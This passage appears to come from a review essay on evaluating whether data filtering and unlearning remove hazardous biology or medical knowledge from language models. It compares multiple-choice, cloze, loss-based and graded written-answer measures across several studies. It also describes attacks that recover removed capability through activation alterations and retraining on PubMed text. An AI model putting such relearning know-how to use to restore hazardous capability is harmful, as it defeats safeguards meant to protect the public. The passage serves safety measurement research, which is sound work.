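These calculations assume that a model with no relevant knowledge would score 25%. The choice-only results make that doubtful, even on the 868 questions. Llama 3.3 answered about 696 of the 1,273 questions correctly from the answer choices alone. Subtracting the 405 leaves 291 of the 868, or 33.5%. The same calculation gives 28.7% for Llama 4 Scout and 26.8% for OLMo 2. The strongly filtered model scored 34.68% on the 868 when it was shown the questions, hardly more than Llama 3.3 scored without them. Its score may therefore reflect very little knowledge of the answers.

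The result depends heavily on the choice of floor. The strong filter's reduction on the 868 questions is 47% with a floor of 25%, 52% with OLMo 2's 26.8%, 59% with Llama 4 Scout's figure, and 88% with Llama 3.3's. None of these is the right floor for a filtered model with 6.9 billion parameters, which is much smaller than Llama 3.3 and was trained on less of the biology that helps eliminate wrong answers. The true floor is probably nearer the low end, but nobody has measured it. The unfiltered model may also need a higher floor than the filtered one because it is better at eliminating wrong answers, but the formula uses the same floor for both.

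The three large models' scores on the 868 remaining questions are also lower than another model's might be, because the researchers removed the questions on which these three did well. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such filtering going badly wrong. Other researchers had made GoldenSwag by removing guessable questions from HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. Models that were only given the options in a prompt did find the answers harder to guess. But when Chandak and colleagues trained a small model on the options alone, it reached 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on HellaSwag. On MMLU, whose questions come largely from real examinations, the same method reached 39%.

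Nobody trained the *Deep Ignorance* models on WMDP options, so they may never have learned such cues. A model may also ignore cues when it can use the question. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built a set of 820 common-sense questions to detect reliance on the options, and found none in the 12 models they tested. That is a good reason not to dismiss multiple-choice scores in general. It is less reassuring for a filtered model, because the questions cover the subject removed from its training data, and when it can't answer from the question it has only the options to go on.

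### Scoring one answer at a time

O'Brien and colleagues also used cloze scoring, in which the model sees the question with one answer at a time, and the answer with the highest average log-probability per token counts as its choice. *LLMs Struggle with Abstract Meaning Comprehension More Than Expected* (2026) traces this approach to the 2020 paper on GPT-3.

The researchers had OpenAI's o3 model identify the 197 questions that make no sense without the full list of options, and used the other 1,076. The next table compares the two formats, using scores from EleutherAI's model page. It includes an extra-weak filter, with a more lenient classifier that removed only 0.94% of the web documents, and two versions of circuit breaking, a method applied to a finished, unfiltered model.

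| Model | Multiple choice, 868 questions | Cloze, 1,076 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% |
| Extra-weak filter | 38.02% | 29.37% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% |
| Circuit breaking | 29.49% | 29.09% |
| Circuit breaking with adversarial training | 27.42% | 24.44% |

In the cloze format, both main filters reduced the model's accuracy to chance. Guessing on 1,076 questions usually gives a score within about 2.6 points of 25%, and both scores fall inside that range. The weak filter removed 42% of above-chance accuracy on the full multiple-choice test, 51% on the 868 questions and 84% in the cloze format. Depending on the test used, someone could claim that the filter removed less than half of the knowledge or most of it.

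The floor effect cannot explain all of this difference, because the model trained with the extra-weak filter scored above chance in both formats. Even so, that filter removed 28% of above-chance accuracy in multiple choice and 61% in the cloze format. A more likely explanation is that a model needs less knowledge to recognise an answer among four than to give it a high probability on its own. In line with this, Sondej and Yang (2025) report in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* that an eight-billion-parameter model trained to give hazardous answers a low probability largely stopped recalling them but could still recognise them in multiple-choice questions. They consider recognition much less harmful than recall, which is a reason to give the cloze score some weight.

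The comparison between formats is flawed because the two columns cover different questions. The set of 868 excludes all the shortcut questions, while the set of 1,076 must include at least 208 of them. At least 671 questions appear in both sets, and comparing the formats on only those questions would be fairer.

#### The ranking depends on the format

Circuit breaking trains a model so that its internal activity on hazardous text no longer resembles the original model's, while its activity on harmless text stays the same. It lowered the score on the 868 multiple-choice questions to 29.49%, clearly below either filtered model's score. In the cloze format, both filtered models scored lower than the circuit-broken model's 29.09%. A developer choosing between plain circuit breaking and the strong filter would therefore reach opposite conclusions from the two tests.

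Sampling error makes the reversal less certain for the weak filter. Its lead of 2.3 points over circuit breaking in the cloze format is only slightly larger than the standard error of the difference, while the strong filter's lead of 4.7 points is about two and a half times the standard error. The reversal disappears with the improved version of circuit breaking, which trains the model against artificial disturbances of its own activity. That version beat both filters in multiple choice and tied with the strong filter in the cloze format.

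One plausible reason for the reversal is that the two methods damage different abilities. A filtered model lacks facts but can still compare four options, so it gains from seeing them together. Circuit breaking disrupts the model whenever hazardous biology appears in its input, and four options on the subject add more such text, so it would interfere with elimination as well as recall. O'Brien and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

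The filters also rank differently in the two formats. The researchers trained four models with different combinations of the blocklist and the classifier in the two training stages. The model called the weak filter here had the lowest multiple-choice score of the four (33.99%) but the highest cloze score (26.77%). The four scores span less than three points in each format, so much of this ordering may be luck. These tests can show that all four filters removed a lot, but not which one worked best.

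O'Brien and colleagues also attacked the filtered models by directly altering their internal activity. They tuned each alteration on 32 questions and tested it on others. The alterations raised the models' multiple-choice scores surprisingly far, but not their cloze scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the alterations made the models better at answering multiple-choice questions in general. If so, a developer who looked only at the multiple-choice scores would wrongly conclude that the attack had recovered hazardous knowledge.

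#### What cloze scoring gets wrong

A cloze score near chance does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge being tested. The model may have learned the fact but give the official wording a low probability because it gives other wordings a higher one. When the options appear together, the same model can use what it has learned to pick the closest one, however it is worded.

Dividing an answer's log-probability by its length introduces another distortion. Suppose the right answer has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02. A wrong answer has ten tokens. The first has a probability of 0.02, and the other nine have 0.5 each because they follow naturally from the words before them. The average log-probability is −2.30 for the right answer and −1.02 for the wrong one, so the wrong answer scores higher even though each contains one unlikely token. Without the division, the right answer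 would score higher, but short answers would have an advantage on every question.

Since the longest option in WMDP is often correct, this distortion could help a model that knows no biology. The filtered models' scores near 25% suggest that it did not help them much. Filtering may create a bias in the opposite direction. A model that has seen few documents with specialist terms will assign those terms low probability, and may score a wrong answer in everyday language above a correct one full of jargon. Its cloze score would then overstate how much knowledge filtering had removed.

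Results for other open models show how much knowledge the cloze format can miss. O'Brien and colleagues tested Gemma-3 4B, a small model from Google, and it scored 52.42% on the 868 multiple-choice questions, nine points more than their unfiltered model. In the cloze format it scored 36.15%, about the same as the unfiltered model's 36.34%. Either Gemma was only better at using the answer options, or it knew more biology and the cloze format failed to detect it. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.43% on the full set of multiple-choice questions but 46.28% in the cloze format, a drop that can't reflect lost knowledge because the model itself hadn't changed.

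Multiple choice probably understates what the filters removed, because part of the remaining score comes from elimination. The cloze format probably overstates it, because it misses facts that the model could use if it saw them in a list. Together, the two formats suggest that the filters removed at least about half of the measurable WMDP knowledge and possibly nearly all of it. Written answers could narrow this range if someone first trained these models to follow instructions.

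### Practice, false biology and an open book

O'Brien and colleagues ran three further experiments that help to explain what the scores measure. One addresses a concern left over from Anthropic's experiment, that a filter might remove exam questions along with the hazardous text and so make the model worse at the multiple-choice format. The researchers trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on an extra 98,764 documents of multiple-choice questions from MMLU's training set, after using the blocklist to remove any hazardous biology.

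Practice raised the unfiltered model's score on the 868 questions from 43.55% to 45.62%, and the filtered model's from 33.87% to 35.83%. The gap between them stayed at just under ten points, so unfamiliarity with lettered options cannot account for it. The gain of about two points in each model could have come from better use of knowledge or from better guessing. Cloze scores after the practice might have helped distinguish these explanations, but the researchers did not report them.

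The models had already practised the multiple-choice format, so they had little left to learn about it. The final 50 billion tokens of training included 8.4 billion from Flan, a collection of instructions and questions in many formats. EleutherAI also published the models from before that final stage. During the stage, the unfiltered model's score on the 868 questions rose from 38.25% to 42.97%, while its cloze score barely changed, from 36.06% to 36.34%. Most of the gain probably came from skill with multiple-choice questions. The final stage also included scientific papers, but if the model had learned many new facts from them, its cloze score should have risen too.

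Practice with the multiple-choice format changes how large a filter's effect appears. On the 868 questions, the unfiltered model led the strongly filtered one by 5.0 points before the final stage and by 7.6 points after it. Its lead in the cloze format hardly changed (10.4 points before and 11.9 after). With less practice, multiple choice would have shown a smaller effect from the same blocklist. Researchers should therefore give both models enough practice before comparing them, and the equal gains from the extra MMLU questions are good evidence that these two had enough.

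#### Higher scores from false text

The researchers had hoped to make the strong filter more effective by teaching the model falsehoods. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two altered versions of the biology papers that come with WMDP. One version replaced advanced terms, names and numbers with wrong ones that a layperson would find plausible. The other replaced the specialist content with jumbled school-level facts about cells and made little sense. The researchers mixed these documents into the data for the final training stage of strongly filtered models.

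Training on false documents often raised models' WMDP scores. If the scores measured only correct knowledge, they should have fallen or stayed the same. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them exploit cues in the questions. A model familiar with the vocabulary can better guess which options belong together or which one sounds like a scientific finding, even if it learned that vocabulary from false text.

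The result is a reason to be wary of small gains on WMDP, such as a few points gained by a filtered model after training on new biology text. The model may have become more fluent in the subject without learning any usable facts. The evidence is imperfect because the rewritten text may still have contained some true statements. For the more plausible version, Claude was prompted to keep common knowledge unchanged. Some of the gain in this experiment could therefore be real learning, though probably not of the specialist facts that WMDP tests.

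#### When the passage is in the prompt

Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the 1,000 questions for the open-book test, and the models answered them with and without the matching abstract. The researchers asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory, that a layperson would find hard, and that would be trivial with the abstract. They also told Claude not to make the right answer the longest.

Without the abstract, the filtered model scored near chance on new questions whose author had tried to avoid the length cue. Filtered models scored higher, about 34%, on the 868 WMDP questions. This suggests that part of the 34% comes from badly matched options, but the evidence is weak because the new questions may have been harder.

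With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered model scored close to the unfiltered one. EleutherAI suggests that a small gap remains because a model answers best when it can combine the text with what it already knows. Models that combined filtering with circuit breaking did badly even with the abstract, until the researchers trained them further on hazardous biology papers. After that training, no model remained resistant in this open-book test.

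A WMDP score near chance is therefore almost no evidence of what a model can do once it has the facts. But the open-book test is easy, because it supplied exactly the right abstract and the model only had to match one of four options to a statement in it, which mostly takes careful reading. Someone using the model for real work would have to find the right papers, notice when they disagree and turn them into a procedure. Neither the closed-book nor the open-book score shows whether a filtered model would be much worse at this than an unfiltered one or just as good.

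## Filtered medical knowledge: one set of models under three kinds of test

O'Brien and colleagues kept to multiple-choice and cloze scoring, partly because their models had too little training in answering people. Rathi and Radford, in their January 2026 paper on token-level filtering, trained their filtered models to chat, so they could score the same models on text prediction, multiple choice and written answers. They filtered out medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject.

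Rathi and Radford used medical knowledge as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge because tests such as WMDP need larger models than they trained. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Medicine is common on the web, and there are several public medical exams. Even so, they write that they needed fairly large models to get any signal from those exams.

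Their definition of medicine comes mostly from the topics in the exams they used as tests. It includes symptoms, treatments, physiology and virology, and leaves out psychology, public health and pregnancy. The filter is therefore closely related to the exams, as O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist was to WMDP. The consumer health questions used for the written answers did not shape the definition, so they are a slightly more independent check.

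Rathi and Radford compared a document filter, which drops every document that a classifier rates as medical, with two versions of token filtering. In the masking version, the model still reads medical words but is never trained to predict them. In the removal version, a placeholder also replaces those words, so the model doesn't read them either. Passing mentions of medicine are common. For example, one of the paper's sample texts is an article on hydroponic farming that mentions *E. coli* and salmonella. By the classifiers' count, about 23% of documents contain no medical tokens, and the document classifier flagged 18% as medical, so at least 59% contain some medical text and still pass the document filter.

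### Text prediction, converted into compute

The first measure is loss on medical text that was not in the models' training data. Loss is the average of −log p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. It is the logarithm of perplexity, which Chen and colleagues used for prose and code. Loss has no floor like the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test, so it can show differences between two models with very little medical knowledge.

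A rise in loss is hard to interpret by itself, so Rathi and Radford converted it into training compute. They plotted the medical loss of their unfiltered models against the compute spent on each. From that curve they read off C_b, the compute at which an unfiltered model would predict medical text as badly as the filtered one. If the filtered model used compute C_f, then

slowdown = C_f / C_b

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold for token removal and around 30-fold for document filtering. If training text grows in proportion to the number of parameters, compute grows with the square of model size. Under that assumption, the token-removal model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters, and the document-filtered model about as well as one with 330 million.

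Token removal is clearly the stronger filter on this measure, but the compute figures exaggerate its lead. Its slowdown is more than 200 times as large, which doesn't mean it removed more than 200 times as much medical knowledge. Loss falls slowly as compute C grows, roughly in proportion to C^(−α) with a small α, so a moderate difference in loss becomes a very large difference in compute. If α were 0.05, for example, a 30-fold slowdown would mean a medical loss 19% above the unfiltered model's, and a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean one 56% above it.

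Loss also covers every token in a medical text, including stock phrases and specialist vocabulary. A model that had never been trained on the word "anticoagulant" would have a high loss on a page about blood clots even if it had learned that some drugs thin the blood. Rathi and Radford's other two measures come closer to testing knowledge of medical facts.

### Exams at chance level

Before the exams, Rathi and Radford trained the models on about 122,000 questions, most of them from reading-comprehension tests. Accuracy on held-out questions of the same kinds rose from 23% to 66%. This largely rules out the possibility that a model had learned an answer but couldn't give its letter.

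The evaluation used the medical subjects in MMLU and two medical exams: MedMCQA, which draws on Indian medical entrance examinations, and MedQA-USMLE, which is based on the American licensing examination. The filtered models did substantially worse than the unfiltered one on all three, and scored near chance on MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE. Their scores on non-medical subjects stayed about the same, apart from a slight fall in biology after token filtering.

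Token-filtered models scored lower than the document-filtered model on MedQA-USMLE and MMLU's medical subjects, but Rathi and Radford report no such gap on MedMCQA. In an appendix, they repeat these exams with cloze scoring, using versions of the models from before the question practice. Token filtering again lowered medical scores more than document filtering did, but all the filtered models scored around chance.

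A reader who saw only the exam results could reasonably conclude that both filters had removed nearly everything and that the choice between them hardly mattered. The floor effect explains why. Suppose that one filtered model knows 4% of the answers on a four-option exam and another knows 0.4%, and that both guess on the rest. Their expected accuracies are

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 28.0%

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.004 = 25.3%

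MedQA-USMLE's test set has 1,273 questions, so the gap of 2.7 points has a standard error of about 1.7 points if the two models' errors are independent. Two models with equally little medical knowledge would differ by at least 2.7 points about one time in eight. If the models had to write their answers and could not guess, the first would get about 51 questions right and the second about five, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

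### Written answers to health questions

For the written test, Rathi and Radford trained the models on 460,000 example conversations and asked them questions from HealthSearchQA, a set of health questions people commonly search for online. Claude Sonnet 4, a much more capable model from Anthropic, graded each reply yes or no on correctness, relevance and coherence.

Token filtering damaged answers far more than document filtering did here, but the paper gives two sets of figures for the damage. According to the main text, answers from token-filtered models were ten times less correct and four times less relevant and coherent than the unfiltered model's. The chart's caption gives a fall of up to 20 times for correctness and three times for relevance and coherence. The words "up to" might explain the difference in the correctness figures, since one version of token filtering may have done worse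 than the other, but they can't explain the difference in the relevance and coherence figures. In both the text and the chart, document filtering falls between the unfiltered model and token filtering.

The mismatch matters less than it seems to, because when few answers are correct, a small difference in their number changes the ratio a lot. If the unfiltered model got 40% right, a tenfold fall would leave 4% and a twentyfold fall 2%. A cautious reading is that correct answers became at least ten times rarer and relevant ones three or four times rarer.

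| Measure, 1.8-billion-parameter models | Document filtering | Token filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on medical text, as compute | about 30-fold slowdown | over 7,000-fold slowdown (removal version) |
| MedMCQA | near chance | near chance |
| MedQA-USMLE | near chance | near chance, somewhat lower |
| MMLU medical subjects | below the unfiltered model | lower again |
| Cloze scoring of medical exams | around chance | around chance, somewhat lower |
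| Correct written answers | fewer than the unfiltered model | 10 to 20 times fewer than the unfiltered model |

The exams could be accurate and the other measures misleading if both filters removed nearly all the medical facts and token filtering also made the models clumsy with medical language, which raises loss and spoils written answers. This explanation is probably partly right, but correctness fell much further than relevance. If every correct answer was also relevant, the share of relevant answers that were correct fell by a factor of 2.5 on the main text's figures and nearly seven on the caption's. So the token-filtered models were wrong more often even when they stayed on the subject. They could also still write, since they did about as well as the unfiltered model on some 3,000 general requests, though that check comes from a single training run.

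Correctness is a loose measure here because the grading instructions had Claude judge whether a reply was factually correct in isolation, even if it didn't answer the question. An irrelevant but true remark could pass, as could vague advice to see a doctor. Graders also make mistakes, which matter more when two models' scores are closer than these were.

The comparison doesn't show which filter a developer should use, because a stricter document filter would have removed more medical knowledge. Rathi and Radford varied the strictness of both filters on models with 521 million parameters, and token filtering harmed performance on biology less than document filtering did at the same loss on medical text.

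### How the filtered models go wrong

The sample answers show differences between models that would all score close to 25% on an exam. One question was how adults usually get botulism. The unfiltered model's answer correctly described food contaminated with a toxin-producing bacterium. The document-filtered model's answer also described contaminated food, but named the wrong microbes. The masking model's answer listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The removal model's answer described botulism as a new kind of cell formed by cell division, and then repeated itself.

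The document-filtered model scores near chance on medical exams but evidently retained some useful medical knowledge. When asked how to treat a clot in an artery, it suggested physical therapy and, correctly, anticoagulants. The masking model called the clot an infection of the heart and liver. Rathi and Radford print answers to only five randomly chosen questions, too few to show how often each kind of error occurs.

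Some failures are obvious to any reader. One filtered model called bone cysts a type of bacteria and then wrote "bacteria" over and over. Other answers are fluent but false. The document-filtered model described diabetic retinopathy, which is eye damage caused by diabetes, as a rare genetic condition in which the pancreas makes too little insulin. A patient might well believe this description because it reads like an entry in a medical encyclopedia.

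A multiple-choice exam can't distinguish these failures, because the model only picks a letter. Models that would write confident nonsense, repeat one word or write nothing all score about 25% if they have no information about the right option.

Someone who gets no answer or gibberish looks elsewhere, but someone who gets a plausible falsehood may act on it. A developer might welcome this if the question is about a weapon, because false instructions could waste an attacker's time and materials. However, the same model would also mislead a student or nurse who asks an innocent question on a related subject, and the developer would want to know that before releasing it.

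A developer could instead train the filtered model to decline health questions. Rathi and Radford trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse these and answer general ones. The token-removal model refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of general requests. The document-filtered model refused general requests almost as often as medical ones. The two filtered models thus behaved very differently after the same further training, though both had scored near chance on MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE.

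### A finer score for small models

Researchers can get more information from exam questions without asking a model to write. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also filtered medicine out of FineWeb-Edu and trained models with up to 1.03 billion parameters. Because accuracy can be near chance in models of this size, they instead show the model a question without options and calculate its loss on the correct answer, averaged over the answer's tokens. They call this task loss and average it over four checkpoints from the last tenth of training to reduce noise.

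Their medical score combines MedMCQA, MedQA-USMLE, MMLU's medical subjects and MedQuAD, a collection of medical questions with written reference answers. In the largest models, document filtering raised medical task loss by 1.27 compared with no filtering, and token filtering raised it by 3.04. With natural logarithms, the typical probability of each token in a correct answer fell to 28% of the unfiltered model's after document filtering (e^(−1.27)) and to about 5% after token filtering (e^(−3.04)). The two filters are easy to tell apart on this scale. The result also supports Rathi and Radford's ranking, with new models and a different document classifier.

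Task loss, like any score based only on the correct answer's probability, also rises when a model is merely unfamiliar with the vocabulary. Many of MedQuAD's reference answers are long passages, where much of the loss comes from ordinary medical prose rather than the fact in question.

*DETER* also contains direct evidence that predicting medical text and answering medical questions are different abilities. Glarou and Jaggi trained their filtered models further on PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, until they predicted PubMed text as well as the unfiltered model did. The document-filtered model with 521 million parameters needed only about 120,000 tokens to reach this point, but its medical task loss did not recover. The loss was 1.37 above the unfiltered model's before this training and 1.54 above it afterwards. Part of the rise may reflect a drift away from the question format, because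 loss on non-medical questions also rose by about 0.1. The same pattern appeared in the two smaller sizes.

This affects how to interpret the paper's main result, which measures relearning by PubMed loss. Glarou and Jaggi supplemented filtering by adjusting the model every 50 training steps to make some of the removed medical documents less probable. They then counted the PubMed tokens each model needed to match the unfiltered model's PubMed loss. At 1.03 billion parameters, the count was 0.10 million after document filtering, 0.23 million after token filtering and 2.09 million with the added adjustments, about 20 times the count for document filtering alone. This is good evidence that medical text became harder to relearn, but weaker evidence about how much training would restore the ability to answer medical questions.

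The token count also ranks methods differently from task loss. RMU, the unlearning method that Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP, raised medical task loss by 4.69 when applied to the largest document-filtered model, compared with 4.09 for the added step. Yet the RMU model needed only 0.15 million PubMed tokens to reach the finishing line. On these figures, a developer could prefer RMU if they expect people to use the model as released, but should not if they expect people to retrain it.

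### From medicine to weapons biology

The lesson about measurement applies almost unchanged to weapons biology. Random guessing scores about 25% on four-option questions in any subject, so two models that both score near chance on WMDP could also differ a good deal in what they can write. The reason for scoring written answers separately for relevance and truth also applies, since a model can lose specialist facts in any field and still write fluently about it.

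The sizes of the effects probably don't carry over from medicine to weapons. Medicine is everywhere on the web, so an unfiltered model learns a lot that filtering can remove. Detailed text about weapons is rare, so a small model may learn little from it even without filtering, which may have limited the fall that Chen and colleagues measured. The advantage of token filtering over document filtering may also be smaller. An article about farming can mention that salmonella causes food poisoning, which is a medical fact, but passing mentions of a dangerous pathogen seldom include the technical details an attacker would need.

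Medicine is also easier to separate from neighbouring subjects. Rathi and Radford could accept the loss of virology along with medicine because nobody planned to use these models for research. A developer filtering a real product would want to remove a small part of virology and keep the rest. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that filtering is hard to get right for such dual-use knowledge. A test of this filtering would need questions on both the virology to be removed and the virology to be kept, which are much harder to tell apart than medicine and biology.

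How well filtering would work at larger scales is also uncertain. As models grew, both kinds of filtering set them back by a larger factor of compute, but the largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents a filter misses or from examples that a search tool supplies. Glarou and Jaggi likewise say that their results do not establish the same trends for hazardous capabilities or larger models.

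The health questions are also much easier than the tasks an attacker would need help with. A short paragraph can explain how people catch botulism, whereas a laboratory procedure has many steps that depend on one another. A model that fails the health questions as badly as the token-filtered models did is very unlikely to manage such a procedure from memory. But a model that answers every question in HealthSearchQA could still be useless in a laboratory.

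## Unlearned models: equal choice scores, different written answers

Rathi and Radford could compare exam scores with written answers because they filtered out medicine, a subject their small models could learn. Filtering studies have not made the same comparison on WMDP, but unlearning studies have, and for many methods at once, because altering a finished model takes far less compute than pretraining a new one.

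Unlearning experiments usually lack an equivalent of the filtered model, one trained from the start without the unwanted text. Such a model would be the ideal comparison for an unlearned one, but the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes this retraining as infeasible for modern language models. Researchers therefore compare the unlearned model with the original, which shows how far a score has fallen but not how far it would fall if the knowledge were absent.

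### Twelve methods, scored twice

In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027, first released in October 2025) applied twelve unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model with eight billion parameters. Some of the methods, such as negative preference optimization (NPO), train the model to give hazardous text a lower probability. Others, such as RMU, push the model's internal activity on hazardous text towards a random direction. The rest train it to decline or to answer like someone ignorant of the subject. ELM, for example, trains the model to imitate what the original model writes when prompted to act as a novice in bioweapons.

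Fan and colleagues scored each model on WMDP by the letter it chose and again by what it wrote. For the written answers they used an entailment score. One statement entails another if a person who accepts the first would normally accept the second too. A small language model trained to recognise this relation reads the written answer and the reference answer, and labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The score is

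entailment score = (answers that entail the reference answer) / (all answers)

In the bread example, suppose the reference answer is "salt tightens gluten." The answer "salt tightens gluten and slows the absorption of water" entails the reference, and the extra detail doesn't change that. "Salt affects the dough" is neutral because it is too vague, and "salt loosens gluten" contradicts the reference. Only the first answer counts as correct.

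One WMDP question in the paper asks about a risk of obtaining virions, which are complete virus particles. The correct option, B, is that someone could re-create dangerous pathogens. The original model wrote out that option, which scores 1. The NPO model repeated a meaningless string, and the RMU model wrote "it is not the way it is added by someone". Neither answer entails anything about pathogens, so both score 0. In the lettered format, both unlearned models chose D.

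Over the whole test, the original model had an entailment score of 0.70. NPO lowered it to 0.02 and RMU to 0.16, although the choice accuracies of the two resulting models were only one point apart. ELM lowered it only to 0.38. The table compares NPO and RMU on this model and on the larger Qwen2.5-14B.

| Model and method | WMDP choice accuracy | Entailment score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, NPO | 28% | 0.02 | 46% |
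| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 27% | 0.16 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, NPO | 36% | 0.28 | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, RMU | 32% | 0.34 | 76% |

RMU's entailment score of 0.16 is doubtful evidence that more knowledge survived, although Fan and colleagues interpret higher scores that way. In the virion example, the original model's written answer begins with the letter B, so the four options were apparently still in the prompt. If they were there for every question, a model with no relevant knowledge could score 0.25 by always copying an option at random, or 0.16 by doing so in 64% of its replies. The original model's 0.70 is consistent with the options being in every prompt, since it is close to the 72% that the related Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored on lettered questions in O'Brien and colleagues' tests. The difference between 0.02 and 0.16 may therefore mostly reflect whether the model could still write a sensible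 phrase.

The Qwen results support that reading. The two models' entailment scores are close, but the NPO model solved none of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, while the RMU model solved 90%. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the NPO model scored 14% and the RMU model 45%. Perhaps the NPO model could still answer some WMDP questions because the answers can be a few words long, while a mathematics solution takes several correct sentences. A developer who had tested both models only on WMDP and MMLU would have thought them nearly interchangeable.

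### Two routes to the same wrong letter

The usual scoring procedure misses broken writing because it compares the probabilities of only four possible next tokens, the letters A to D. In an invented example, an NPO model gives these letters probabilities of 0.0010, 0.0011, 0.0009 and 0.0012, and gives 0.95 to a junk token. The software records D, the most likely of the four letters. It would also record D for an RMU model that gave the letters 0.20, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.40. When writing freely, the NPO model would produce junk and the RMU model would produce an answer.

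Fan and colleagues found this pattern in the models' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. NPO had pushed the logits for all four letters down to similarly low values, and the tokens with the highest logits belonged to malformed text. RMU left the logits closer to the original model's but changed the ranking of the options. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) also found that, across the WMDP biology questions, NPO and similar methods left a few tokens, often rare or irrelevant, with far higher logits than the rest.

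A developer can detect this without grading any written answers by adding up the probabilities of the four letters. In the invented example, the sum is 0.0042 for the NPO model and 0.95 for the RMU model. But the developer could not tell from the sum what RMU did. A change in how the model ranks the four options could mean that the right one no longer stands out, or that training pushed it below the others. In the second case, the model can still distinguish the right answer from the others, and its choice accuracy understates what it knows.

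### Marking a written answer

The simplest automatic graders count the words that an answer shares with the reference, so they can give a low score to a correct paraphrase and a high score to a false sentence that differs from the reference by one word. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) compared such a score with human judgements on 360 queries and found poor agreement. Judgements from a language model given the question and the right answer matched the human ones almost perfectly.

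Fan and colleagues repeated their grading with a larger entailment model and with GPT-4o mini, a general language model from OpenAI. The table includes DPO and IDK+AP, two methods that train the model to decline to answer.

| Method | Small entailment model | Large entailment model | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| ELM | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| DPO | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
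| RMU | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| IDK+AP | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| NPO | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

All three graders ranked these methods in the same order. GPT-4o mini was stricter with the original model, but the share of the score that remains after unlearning hardly depends on the grader. For RMU, it is 23% with the small entailment model and 19% with GPT-4o mini. The choice of grader therefore doesn't explain the differences between methods. All three graders could still share a mistake, such as giving credit for an option copied by luck, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation would add evidence.

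A grader is much more accurate when it has a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues used Scott's π to measure agreement, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On mathematics problems that software can mark exactly, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.98 with the reference answer and 0.72 without it. A grader with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the reference. On the same problems, lettered multiple choice scored 0.26, mostly because models picked right answers that they could not produce, and cloze scoring reached 0.07.

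Chandak and colleagues also had people mark 800 written answers to questions from two hard exams. Recent language models, given a reference answer, agreed with a human marker about as well as two humans agreed with each other. This result covers only questions that have one right answer and make sense without the options, and filtering for such questions removed more than half of the questions. A written version of WMDP would probably lose many more questions than O'Brien and colleagues dropped for cloze scoring.

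Newer studies find that a language model's error rate in grading depends on the kind of answer. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), where the answers were whole numbers, GPT-5's grades matched those from exact rules on 99.31% of about 70,000 answers. Legal answers were harder to grade. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a language model agreed with human raters on 88.3% of answers, and nearly all its errors came from grading too strictly. It rejected 15% of the answers that the humans accepted, including some that were true but less specific than the reference answer.

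Incomplete reference answers cause similar errors. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested graders on 998 answers to general-knowledge questions and had people check the facts in 400 of them. Three language-model graders that saw only the reference answers marked correct answers 0.16 to 0.20 below full marks on average, and gave wrong answers scores of 0.03 to 0.07. In an earlier sample, exact matching rejected 48 of 115 correct answers. WMDP supplies one wording of each answer, so a grader could easily reject a dangerous answer for taking a different but valid route.

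Longer work, such as a protocol or a data analysis, has no single right answer, so an expert writes a rubric, a list of things that good work must contain, and a person or a model checks each item. *BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on the analysis of biological images. A model graded each agent's choice of method and quality control against a rubric written by experts, and software separately compared the agent's results with published results. The rubric score did not show which analyses were correct. Similarly, a laboratory protocol may score high on a rubric and still not work.

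Human experts are the usual standard for grading, but they are slow and sometimes disagree. Feng and colleagues' two fact-checkers gave different labels to 44 of the 400 answers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, asks developers to state who the graders were, whether they knew which answers came from a model, how many marked each answer and how well they agreed. For automatic graders, it asks whether anyone compared the grades with those of an expert or another grader.

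### How a lenient grader brings back a floor

Grading errors can replace the 25% floor of multiple choice with another one. Suppose that a grader accepts a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share m of right ones. A model that truly answers a share c correctly then gets the measured score

s = (1 − m)c + f(1 − c)

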